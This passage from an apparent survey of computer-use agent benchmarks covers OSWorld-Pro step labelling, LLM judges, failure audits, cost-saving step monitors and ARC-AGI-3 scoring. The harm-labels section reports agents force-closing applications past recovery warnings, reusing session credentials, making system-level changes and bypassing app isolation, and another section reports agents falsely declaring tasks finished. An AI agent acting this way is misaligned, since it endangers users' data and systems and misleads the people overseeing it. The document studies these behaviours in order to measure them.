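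Even for people, a task with fewer steps isn't necessarily quicker. *OS-Omni* (2026) recorded people working on tasks across five operating systems. They averaged 45.6 steps and 207 seconds per task on Android, compared with 89.4 steps and 165 seconds on macOS. The tasks and apps differ between systems, and some interfaces respond more slowly or take longer to check.

For AI agents, the number of tokens and their cost also matter. Wang and colleagues report steps, tokens and cost for their OSWorld-Pro tasks. The last column below divides the average cost by the completion rate to give the cost per completed task.

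| Model | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 67.1 | 67,070 | $5.60 | $7.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 98.8 | 30,886 | $4.95 | $6.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 108.7 | 40,805 | $2.47 | $3.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | 23,493 | $3.36 | $4.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | 39,595 | $9.56 | $12.78 |
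| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60.2 | 41,377 | $0.51 | $0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.8% | 54.9 | 43,778 | $4.98 | $7.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 71.7 | 18,967 | $2.81 | $4.76 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 75.0 | 26,940 | $0.20 | $0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 42.2 | 125,871 | $5.51 | $14.02 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 201.3 | 36,952 | $1.04 | $3.60 |

(A task counts as completed if the agent met every subgoal that was possible.)

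Among the models that completed more than 70% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took the fewest steps and cost the most. Claude Sonnet 5 took twice as many steps and cost about a quarter as much. GPT-5.6 Luna is close to Sol in completion rate, steps and output tokens, but Sol costs almost 19 times as much. Most of that difference must come from the price per token, which the developer sets and can change at any time.

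Step counts also leave out token use. Claude Opus 4.8 took slightly fewer steps than Claude Opus 5, so a comparison of steps alone would put it ahead, but it wrote nearly three times as many output tokens per task. It completed two percentage points more tasks, though with 305 tasks that difference could easily be chance.

These averages combine successful and failed runs, and OSWorld-Pro has no reference paths, so the table can't show how many steps were unnecessary. Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring this by counting the steps an agent takes on each subgoal, but their method requires someone to label every step.

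## Labelling each step: subgoals, progress and mistakes

To find the wasted steps in a run, someone has to judge every step separately. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had annotators do this for one agent run on each of the benchmark's 305 tasks. The runs average 55 steps, and each step has four labels, for a total of 67,264. The work took more than 5,000 hours, and a single run could take an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

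### How OSWorld-Pro divides a task

Each task has a list of subgoals, averaging about nine per task and totaling 2,814 across all tasks. A language model drafted the lists and people corrected them. Every subgoal involves a single application, and an agent has either achieved it or not. The subgoals must depend on one another, so the project dropped tasks whose parts an agent could do in any order.

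One task asks for a quarterly business review. The agent creates a spreadsheet of revenue and expenses, then adds totals and a bar chart, writes a report that uses the figures, and builds a presentation that includes the chart. The task has 13 subgoals in total.

The tasks fall into three groups: 117 require less common applications, 109 require at least four applications each, and 79 run on versions of Linux or desktop interfaces that differ from the standard Ubuntu setup.

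### Four questions about each step

Annotators answer these questions in order:

1. **Which subgoal does the step target?** The answer can be the subgoal from the previous step, the one that follows it, or none. In rare cases a step targets several.
2. **Is that subgoal feasible?** The answer is no if something outside the agent's control blocks it, such as a missing file or a menu option that does not exist.
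3. **Does the step make progress?** It has to bring about a visible and meaningful advance. Trying something is not enough.
4. **Does the step complete the subgoal?** Only the step that first fully achieves it gets a yes.

If the answer to the second or third question is "no", the answers to the questions after it must also be "no". Let fₜ, pₜ and cₜ be the answers on feasibility, progress and completion at step t, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then cₜ ≤ pₜ ≤ fₜ.

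Here is an invented run with four subgoals: (1) open `report.docx`, (2) double-space its first two paragraphs, (3) export it as a PDF, and (4) print the PDF on the office printer. The sandbox has no printer.

| Step | Action and result | Subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double-clicks the file, which opens | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Selects the two paragraphs | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
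| 3 | Clicks the wrong button and turns them into a bulleted list | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Undoes the change | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Applies double spacing | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Scrolls up to look at the result again | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Opens the export window | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | Enters a name and saves the PDF | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Opens the print window, which lists no printer | 4 | No | No | No |
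| 10 | Opens the print window again | 4 | No | No | No |

The agent's progress rate is the share of feasible steps that made progress, Σpₜ / Σfₜ, which here is 6/8, or 75%. The agent used eight steps on the three completed subgoals, an average of 2.7 each, and two steps on the infeasible one. Because the benchmark leaves infeasible subgoals out of its completion score, this run counts as fully completed.

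Some of these labels depend on debatable rules. Step 4 counts as progress because the guidelines include restoring an earlier state, so an agent that makes a mistake and then undoes it scores one out of two, even though it ends up where it began. Step 6 does not count because looking at finished work again generally is not progress. It could have counted if the agent had found that only one paragraph was double-spaced. The label therefore depends partly on what the agent found, which it could not have known when it decided to look.

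A subgoal can also count as completed after the agent has undone it, because Wang and colleagues treat a subgoal as completed if any step has a completion label for it. If after step 6 the agent accidentally removed the double spacing, subgoal 2 could still count, but a checker that read the final document would catch the error.

### Can a language model label the steps?

Paying people to label every new agent's runs would be far too expensive, so Wang and colleagues tested LLM judges on the runs people had already labeled. Each judge gets a whole run and answers all four questions for every step. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, labeled the 305 runs for about $250, or 82 cents each.

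The table compares it with a second person, who labeled the same runs without seeing the first person's answers.

| Question | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Completed? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

These figures are macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each answer, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is how often the judge was right when it gave that answer and R is the share of the true cases it found. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. People labeled 84.7% of targets as feasible. A score of 61.9 is weak, given that a judge that always answered "feasible" would have a macro-F1 of about 46 while being right about 85% of the time.

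Feasibility is hard to judge because a failed search doesn't show that something is missing. A command that an agent can't find may be in a submenu it hasn't opened. GPT-5.6 Sol was too optimistic, calling 5.1% of targets infeasible, compared with 15.3% for people. Without reasoning, it called 9.7% infeasible, so reasoning made this error worse.

Progress is also hard to label, because the question can have more than one defensible answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. The human annotators agreed less often on progress and feasibility than on the other two questions, though their agreement was still high (κ of 0.87 and 0.85).

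Automatic labels are therefore much more reliable for checking whether an agent ever completed a subgoal than for calculating its progress rate. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about completion in 94.1% of cases, close to the second person's 95.6%. Progress rates calculated from its labels are especially unreliable for comparing two agents that differ by only a few points. Errors about feasibility also change which steps the progress rate includes. If a judge thought that printing was feasible in the invented run, the rate would fall from 6/8 to 6/10.

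The model used as the judge also scored its own runs. Wang and colleagues are somewhat reassured that it ranked itself below four Claude models. This doesn't rule out favoritism, since a fair judge might have ranked it lower still. Human labels on a sample of each model's runs would be a better test.

### What the labels show about current agents

Wang and colleagues then ran 14 models on the tasks and used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the steps. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same completion rates (77.7% and 75.7%). But Opus 4.8 did much better on tasks with at least four applications (83.5% versus 70.6%), and Opus 5 did better on the unfamiliar Linux setups (74.7% versus 68.4%).

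Some models that do well on the original OSWorld did badly on OSWorld-Pro. Minimax M3 scores 75.2% on OSWorld but completed only 28.9% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, and 10.1% of those on unfamiliar setups. Wang and colleagues suspect that models get little training on these setups because few customers use them.

The labels also allow comparisons between types of action. This table gives the percentage of steps that made progress for each type of action, leaving out infeasible subgoals.

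| Model | All steps | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 41.0 | 89.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 80.0 | 82.7 | 51.6 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 54.5 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 | 48.1 |
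| Minimax M3 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 |

The score for dragging rose 33 points between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, a gap too large for the judge's errors alone to explain. Minimax M3 has trouble with clicks. In one run, it missed the small cross in the corner when trying to close a window. But a low click score doesn't always mean poor aim, because an accurate click on the wrong menu also makes no progress.

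A high progress rate doesn't guarantee good results either, because an agent can work sensibly for a while and then stop too early. The small model Qwen 3.8 27B made progress on a slightly larger share of its steps than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it completed only 32.1% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next table shows how many steps the models spent on each subgoal, depending on how it turned out.

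| Model | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.2% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0% | 5.1 | 12.5 | 20.2 |
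| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.9% | 6.3 | 12.3 | 32.7 |
| Minimax M3 | 52.5% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol needed fewer steps per completed subgoal than Opus 4.8 (4.9 versus 6.7), although a smaller share of its steps made progress. This is possible because the label records whether a step made progress, but not how much. Opening a menu and finishing a whole table both count as one step with progress, so the label doesn't show whether the agent chose the best action available.

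GPT-5.6 Sol also completed more of the subgoals but fewer of the tasks than either Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Opus 5 would have missed an average of about 59% of the subgoals in the tasks it didn't complete (14.4% of all subgoals divided by 24.3% of all tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol about 27%. Because the subgoals come in a fixed order, Opus 5 would then have tended to fail earlier in a task than GPT-5.6 Sol.

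Wang and colleagues interpret Opus 5's low figure for infeasible subgoals as a sign that it quickly recognizes when something can't be done. But the neighboring column shows that Opus 5 gave up after about ten steps whether or not the subgoal was feasible, so it may simply give up early. The figures also depend on feasibility labels, which the judge is worst at assigning.

Averages can hide long unproductive stretches. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal and would get full marks on a final check, but it got stuck several times, once spending 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

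### Naming the cause of a failed run

Step labels show where an agent stopped making progress but not why. In their audit of failed runs, Dong and colleagues set aside wrong verdicts, broken tasks and unclear cases, then assigned a single cause to each of the 122 genuine failures that remained.

| Type of failure | Specific cause | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification and feedback** | Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 |
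| | Stopped too early | 8 |
| | Checked the result wrongly or not at all | 4 |
| **Planning** | Kept planning without finding an alternative | 20 |
| | Broke a stated requirement | 18 |
| | Relied on a feature that did not exist | 5 |
| **Execution** | Chose the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 |
| | Used a tool incorrectly | 6 |
| | Lost information from an earlier step | 2 |
| **Other or ambiguous** | | 14 |

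Verification and feedback account for 39.3% of the failures, planning for 35.2% and execution for 13.9%.

A failed run often contains several mistakes, so Dong and colleagues identify the earliest one that caused the failure. Suppose an agent has to book a table for four, enters two, and later clicks a broken "Confirm" button 20 times. The cause is the wrong party size, which violates a requirement of the task and so counts as a planning failure. The repeated clicking is more conspicuous, but the booking would have been wrong even if the button had worked. To apply this rule, a judge has to imagine how the run would have gone without each mistake, and nobody reran the agents to check.

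The two LLM judges agreed only moderately on the causes of failure (κ = 0.41), much less than on whether the agent had really failed. Repeated actions can be hard to classify because different causes can look exactly alike on the screen. The failure belongs under planning if the agent repeats itself because it can't think of another approach, and under verification and feedback if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that an action had no effect.

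Repetition's lead over planning means little, because moving three of the 36 repetition cases to planning would make planning the largest type. Execution would still be the smallest of the three types even if all 14 other or ambiguous cases belonged to it, so its low share is more secure.

This doesn't contradict Minimax M3's poor results with clicks. The audit assigns one cause to each failed run, while OSWorld-Pro counts every step, including missed clicks that the agent later recovered from.

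*OSWorld 2.0* reports another sign of weak self-correction. In its labels of agents' behavior, error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of every model's activity. The paper concludes that more self-monitoring should improve results considerably. That is plausible, but the percentage could be low either because agents overlook their mistakes or because they make few.

### Labels for harm and side effects

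A step can help with the task and still do damage. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent faced with an unexpected prompt repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. These steps might count as progress because they cleared the obstacle, so harm needs a separate label.

For some of its tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* has automatic checks for side effects, which it reports separately from the score. There are eight, covering four kinds of damage:

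- **Secrets:** whether a planted fake password or key appears in something the agent produced.
- **Files:** whether the agent corrupted, overwrote or deleted documents the user needs.
- **Leftovers:** whether the agent left huge temporary files or unsafe background programs behind (two checks).
- **Permissions:** whether the agent gave a user high-risk privileges, changed the rules for administrator access, got around the isolation of Ubuntu's Snap applications, or left the display open to other programs (four checks).

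Most of these checks examine the machine's final state, so they would miss an agent that enabled administrator access, used it and then restored the old setting. Detecting this requires the record of the run, so *OSWorld 2.0* also searched the runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for ways agents had bypassed the visible interface.

| Behavior | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Made system-level changes | 6 | 35 |
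| Forced an application to close | 11 | 12 |
| Reused login credentials from a session | 7 | 5 |
| Changed an application's internal state directly | 6 | 1 |
| Used a hidden programming interface | 6 | 3 |
| **Any of these** | **27** | **45** |

(Number of tasks out of 108. One task can involve several behaviors.)

*OSWorld 2.0* calls all of these unsafe, but the risk depends on the circumstances. Closing a program can destroy unsaved work, but it may be the only way forward if the program has frozen. The counts measure how often an agent left the expected route, not how often it did harm.

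People also disagree somewhat about safety. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users compare two agents and can rate individual steps with a thumbs up or down. Three annotators independently labeled 100 of the platform's runs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.78 on correctness, 0.70 on efficiency and 0.68 on safety. People agree much less about how an agent should clean up after harm. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when pairs of people were asked which of two recovery plans was better, agreement was barely above chance (κ = 0.15).

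### Using step labels while the agent works

Such labels can also help during a run, if a program can produce them quickly and cheaply enough. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide when a small, cheap model should hand over to a large one.

The system is designed around two ways small models fail. An agent may get stuck and repeat itself, which helps explain why failed runs by the small model EvoCUA-8B were 2.8 times as long as successful ones. Or it may drift, continuing to take reasonable-looking actions after departing from the user's request. Many failed runs ended with the agent declaring that it had finished.

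The small model acts by default, and two monitors read its recent output after every step:

1. The stuck monitor estimates the probability that the agent has stopped making progress. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the large model takes the next step.
2. The milestone monitor also reads the task description and estimates whether the agent has just completed a meaningful part of the task. If so, a stronger model compares the current screenshot with the one from the last milestone and reviews the actions in between. If the work has gone off course, the large model takes over.

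Both monitors are small language models that read only text, so they use little enough compute to run at every step. A larger model labelled their training data by marking whether the agent was stuck in short stretches of earlier runs and whether it completed a milestone.

| Setup on OSWorld | Success | Cost per task | Time per model request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | 2.6 s |
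| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | 8.3 s |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 4.5 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 58.1% | $0.881 | 6.4 s |
| EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 4.1 s |

With Kimi K2.5 as the large model, the combination cost 61% less than using Kimi for every step, and its success rate was about two percentage points lower. The large model took about 40% of the steps. Time per request fell by 46%, but the combination needed slightly more steps. Multiplying average time per request by average steps per task shows that model time per task fell by 39%, from about 186 seconds to 113. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the large model, cost fell by 75% and the success rate by about three percentage points.

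The savings were smaller on WebArena. Pairing the small model AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5.2 cost 38% less than using GPT-5.2 alone, and success fell from 60.1% to 58.8%. GPT-5.2 still had to take more than half of the steps.

Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler design that calls the large model for a check every three, five or seven steps. On WebArena, the best of these intervals reached 52.5% at $0.24 per task, compared with 58.8% at $0.21 for the monitors. Tasks there take only about ten steps, so a check at a fixed interval can easily come too early or too late. On OSWorld, the monitors' lead was about three points, which could be chance.

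The stuck monitor agreed well with the larger model's labels, with an F1 of 91.5%, but the milestone monitor reached only 62.0%. About four in ten of the milestone monitor's alarms were false, and it missed about a third of the milestones. A false alarm leads to little more than an unnecessary check, but a missed milestone gives the agent longer to drift. The labels are also uncertain. When GPT-5.2 labeled the same data again, its milestone labels matched the first set with an F1 of only 77.1%. The comparison used no human labels, so it measures how closely the monitors match a larger model and doesn't establish how often they are right.

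The savings also depend on a large gap between the two models in both ability and price. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna completed almost as many tasks as the far more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol. Handing Luna's difficult steps to Sol would add to the cost and could do little to improve on Sol's success rate.

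## Tasks whose rules, goals or later stages are hidden at the start

People who label the steps of a run know the whole task in advance, but the agent usually doesn't. It may have to find the email that gives a deadline, or press an unfamiliar button to learn what it does. Some tests hide this information on purpose to measure how well an agent discovers it. In these tests, an action that makes no direct progress may still be worth taking for what it reveals.

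### Four things a task can hide

The first section described a task by its states, observations, actions, transition function T and reward function R. Testers can hide the goal (R) or the rules for what actions do (T). They can also put a fact the agent needs in a part of the machine's state that no screenshot has shown yet.

The remaining possibility is an event that arrives from outside while the agent is working. To include it, the transition function needs one more input:

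sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ),

where eₜ is anything that happens at step t without the agent's doing.

| What is hidden | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A game gives no hint of what counts as winning | Guessing what success looks like and testing the guess |
| The rules | Nobody has told the player what the keys do | Experimenting, and predicting the result of the next action |
| A stored fact | The right amount for an expense claim is somewhere among many receipts | Searching, and knowing when to stop |
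| A later event | While the agent books a trip, an email moves the meeting by a day | Noticing the change and revising finished work |

Most desktop tasks come with a stated goal, and models have usually been trained on a lot of text about how menus and files work. The hidden parts of these tasks are mainly facts and events. In OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks, the hidden fact is that the task can't be done. Testers who want to study hidden goals and rules generally use games.

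### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is the purest case of such tasks. It is a set of 135 small games, with no desktop, files, applications or windows. The foundation published 25 and keeps the other 110 private. Half of the private games are for testing models through their developers' online services, and the other half are for a competition.

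Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. A model's prompt includes the goal of winning and the reply format, but not what winning involves. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They rely on ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. Nothing on the grid changes while the player is thinking, so ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether an agent notices events that happen while it works.

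Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, describes the opening of ls20, a public game in which the arrow keys move a small square through a maze. A box in the maze contains a shape, and an icon at the edge of the screen shows the same shape turned a different way. Stepping on a plus-shaped switch changes the icon, and the player has to bring the matching shape to the box. A yellow bar shrinks with every move. The player has to work all of this out from the screen and the effects of the keys.

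The first level of a game is an easy introduction. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and the designers avoided games whose levels only get bigger. The public games have between 6 and 10 levels each.

To find out whether people could solve the games, the foundation had ten members of the public try each one at a test center in San Francisco, with no instructions and about 20 minutes per game. It kept a game only if at least two people completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, which is a much weaker claim than that a typical person can solve them all. In the data published with ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, each public game has 10 to 54 plays. People finished the whole game in 145 of the 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished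 bp35.

### Ruling out luck

A player who presses keys at random will occasionally win a level. To keep this rare, the designers had software play every game at random. It first played for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that could be won by accident. It then played for up to a million steps, in which it had to fail every level after the introductory one.

Random play is a poor way to measure very small probabilities, so the designers also had a program map each level as a graph. Each distinct game state is a point, and each possible action is an arrow to the next state. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the program records that state only once, which keeps the graph small enough to analyze.

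A standard way to calculate the chance of a lucky win from such a map is to work backwards. Let Wₖ(s) be the probability that a random player in state s wins within k moves. It equals 1 if s is a winning state. For any other state, W₀(s) = 0 and

Wₖ(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ Wₖ₋₁(T(s, a)),

where |A| is the number of available actions. In words, the chance of winning from here is the average of the chances from each place the next move could lead.

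The designers allow a random player to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries. If a level has four keys and only one sequence of six moves wins it, a random player succeeds once in 4⁶ = 4,096 tries, which is too often. With a seven-move sequence, the chance falls to one in 16,384, which is within the limit.

The chance of a random win on the first level of ls20 is one in 355, about 28 times this limit. The foundation accepts some lucky wins on introductory levels, which count least toward the score.

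These checks rule out aimless play, but not a systematic search by a program without any understanding of the game. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and tried as many of those as it could. It scored 12.58%, far more than any leading language model scored when the full benchmark came out.

### From action counts to a score

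The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, counts every action that affects the game, but not reasoning or tool calls. An agent that completes a level scores (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%. The designers squared the ratio because they considered 50% too generous for such an agent. The unsquared ratio is the same kind of efficiency measure as SPL, which the foundation names as the inspiration for the score.

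If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is 0.1², or 1%. This can't happen in an official run, because the foundation stops an agent that reaches five times the human baseline. This agent would be stopped after 50 actions and score 0. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

An agent can also be more efficient than the baseline, and the benchmark limits the extra credit for this. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 1.15² = 1.3225. The accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. The current rules from ARC Prize agree with the text, stating that a level can receive at most 1.15. The level score is therefore

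Sₗ = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

Level l has a weight of l, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the game score is

E = min(Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l, Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l·Sₗ) / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ l.

The first term in the minimum prevents an agent from using extra credit to make up for levels it didn't complete. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15, and an agent that completes four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

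The position of the cap affects how many extra actions an agent can take and still score 100%. If an agent earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game, it can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the current rules and still get a perfect score. With the formula in the April paper, it could take 127% more. So a perfect score doesn't mean that an agent matched the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

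The baseline is the median result among people who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle results if an even number of people completed it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates this rule to April 14. Before then, the baseline was the second-best player's result, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize changed the baseline because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach. It raised the cap because a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on almost every level and still lose marks for a single weak one. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

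The median excludes people who gave up. Only two players finished the last level of bp35, which is the most heavily weighted level in that game, so its baseline is the slower player's result.

A single action count also combines the actions spent learning a game with those spent playing it. Suppose one agent spends 10 actions exploring and then carries out a perfect 10-action solution. Another understands the game after 2 actions but takes 18 more to finish. If the baseline is 10 actions, both score 25%, although the first needs to explore better and the second needs to plan better.

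### From below 1% to 100%

The best model scored half a percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, and eight months later a model had a perfect score. The launch scores below come from *ARC-AGI-3* and the others from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
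| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Some recent models score well below the top. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October. The results page doesn't list the scaffold used for each score, although the choice of scaffold can change the score a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

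ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the benchmark's designers, who had expected even an AI system able to finish the games to need far more exploration than a person. The strongest models tended either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

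The efficiency score counts only actions, not time or money, so an agent can think for an hour before each key press without lowering its score. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Exploration, perception or planning

A model that fails at one of these games may have explored badly, misread the grid, or understood the game but planned poorly. Researchers disagree about which of these caused the early models to fail. Most of the evidence is about models from the first half of 2026, particularly Gemini 3.1 Pro.

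The 70 games in *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) use short strings of text, often a single line, instead of a grid. Most have fewer than ten possible actions. Players are not told the rules or the winning conditions. Many games have a practice mode, where a player can experiment without using up the steps allowed for the level.

In one game, the player has learned to activate a letter `n` to build a bridge over a barrier. The third level has a barrier three times as wide, so the bridge is too short. By experimenting in practice mode, the player discovers that standing on a `~` triples the effect. To cross, the player carries the `~` to the barrier, stands on it and builds the bridge from there.

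Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. Battleday and colleagues then gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy, and it won 69. In the remaining game, it completed seven of eight levels instead of two. It also almost stopped using practice mode. Planning was clearly not the main obstacle for this model in these games. The experiment can't separate the effects of hidden rules and hidden goals, because the description supplied both.

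The same researchers rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini, which had scored 0.40% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, completed every level in all five without being told the rules. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23. People were more efficient on the original games, but that advantage did not appear in the text versions.

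This result is decent evidence that spatial perception made ARC-AGI-3 harder for Gemini, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether the original rules would be easy to find without the grid. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the text versions are not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout. Rewriting them may have made the rules simpler as well as easier to read.

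Banwait makes a stronger claim, that perception rather than planning determines success on ARC-AGI-3. The main experiment gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different forms:

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The grid as 4,096 numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture of the grid | 12–24 |
| The picture and a description of its layout | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python programs | 6 |

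(Banwait puts the human baseline at about 10 actions.)

The difference between numbers and a picture is striking, but it comes from a single trial on one level, and the paper doesn't explain how one trial produced a range such as 12 to 24. In a second test, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone and finished in six actions with a written briefing. The briefing explained what the objects did as well as where they were, so the model no longer had to discover the rules. The improvement therefore supports equally well the view that exploration is the main difficulty.

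Banwait's own agent provides a better test. It includes a program that turns each frame into a list of objects and their spatial relations. On the public games, the agent scored 59.4% without the program's written briefing and 63.5% with it. That gain is modest for a factor said to determine the outcome, although the agent had other help reading the grid in both runs. On 23 games not used in its development, the program reconstructed the grid perfectly, but its guesses about what objects were for were right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the kind of guess. An agent may see exactly where a yellow bar is but still need to press a key to learn that the bar shows how many moves remain.

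The foundation had already rejected the idea that perception was the limit. It points out that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers changed only the scaffold. But that scaffold let the model write programs to process earlier frames, and those programs may have handled some of the perception.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that models receive each frame only as text. Whether they can work out the layout from that text is a less pressing question for newer models. GPT-6 Astra evidently did so, since its notes record the player's coordinates, what it is carrying and which way it is facing.

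Liew (2026) argues in *Explore Before You Solve* that the score doesn't necessarily measure exploration, perception or planning, since unintelligent strategies can win the games. Liew claims that such strategies can win all 25 public games: 10 with a single blind action, 8 by repeating one action between 50 and 200 times, and the rest with a little probing or variety.

This claim doesn't hold up well. Liew found that in 18 of the games, a click with empty coordinates crashed the game software and the surrounding library recorded the crash as a win. Liew acknowledges that this is a checker error, not a solution. The other wins are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Liew's random player won none of the 25 games with 200 actions in each, yet a player choosing evenly among seven actions would make the supposedly winning click about 29 times per game. A single action also can't complete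 six or more levels in normal play.

Liew's scores give another reason for caution. Liew reports 0.2116 for an agent that won 4 of the 25 games, or 1.3225 per win. That is the maximum score for a level under the April paper's formula, but the paper caps the score for a whole game at 1. Liew appears to have given each win the maximum level score without applying the cap.

The narrower conclusion that scores on the public games are poor evidence of ability is sound for other reasons. Anyone can study those games in advance, and the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions, so the foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

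The evidence suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble with both the grid and the hidden rules. There is much less evidence that it had trouble with planning. Whether the grid or the rules mattered more probably depended on the game. ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the strongest models on any of these abilities, but DiG-bench still might. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model that Battleday and colleagues tested on all of them. On the 20 hardest games, all the models in the basic scaffold together won only 9. Those tests ended in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6.

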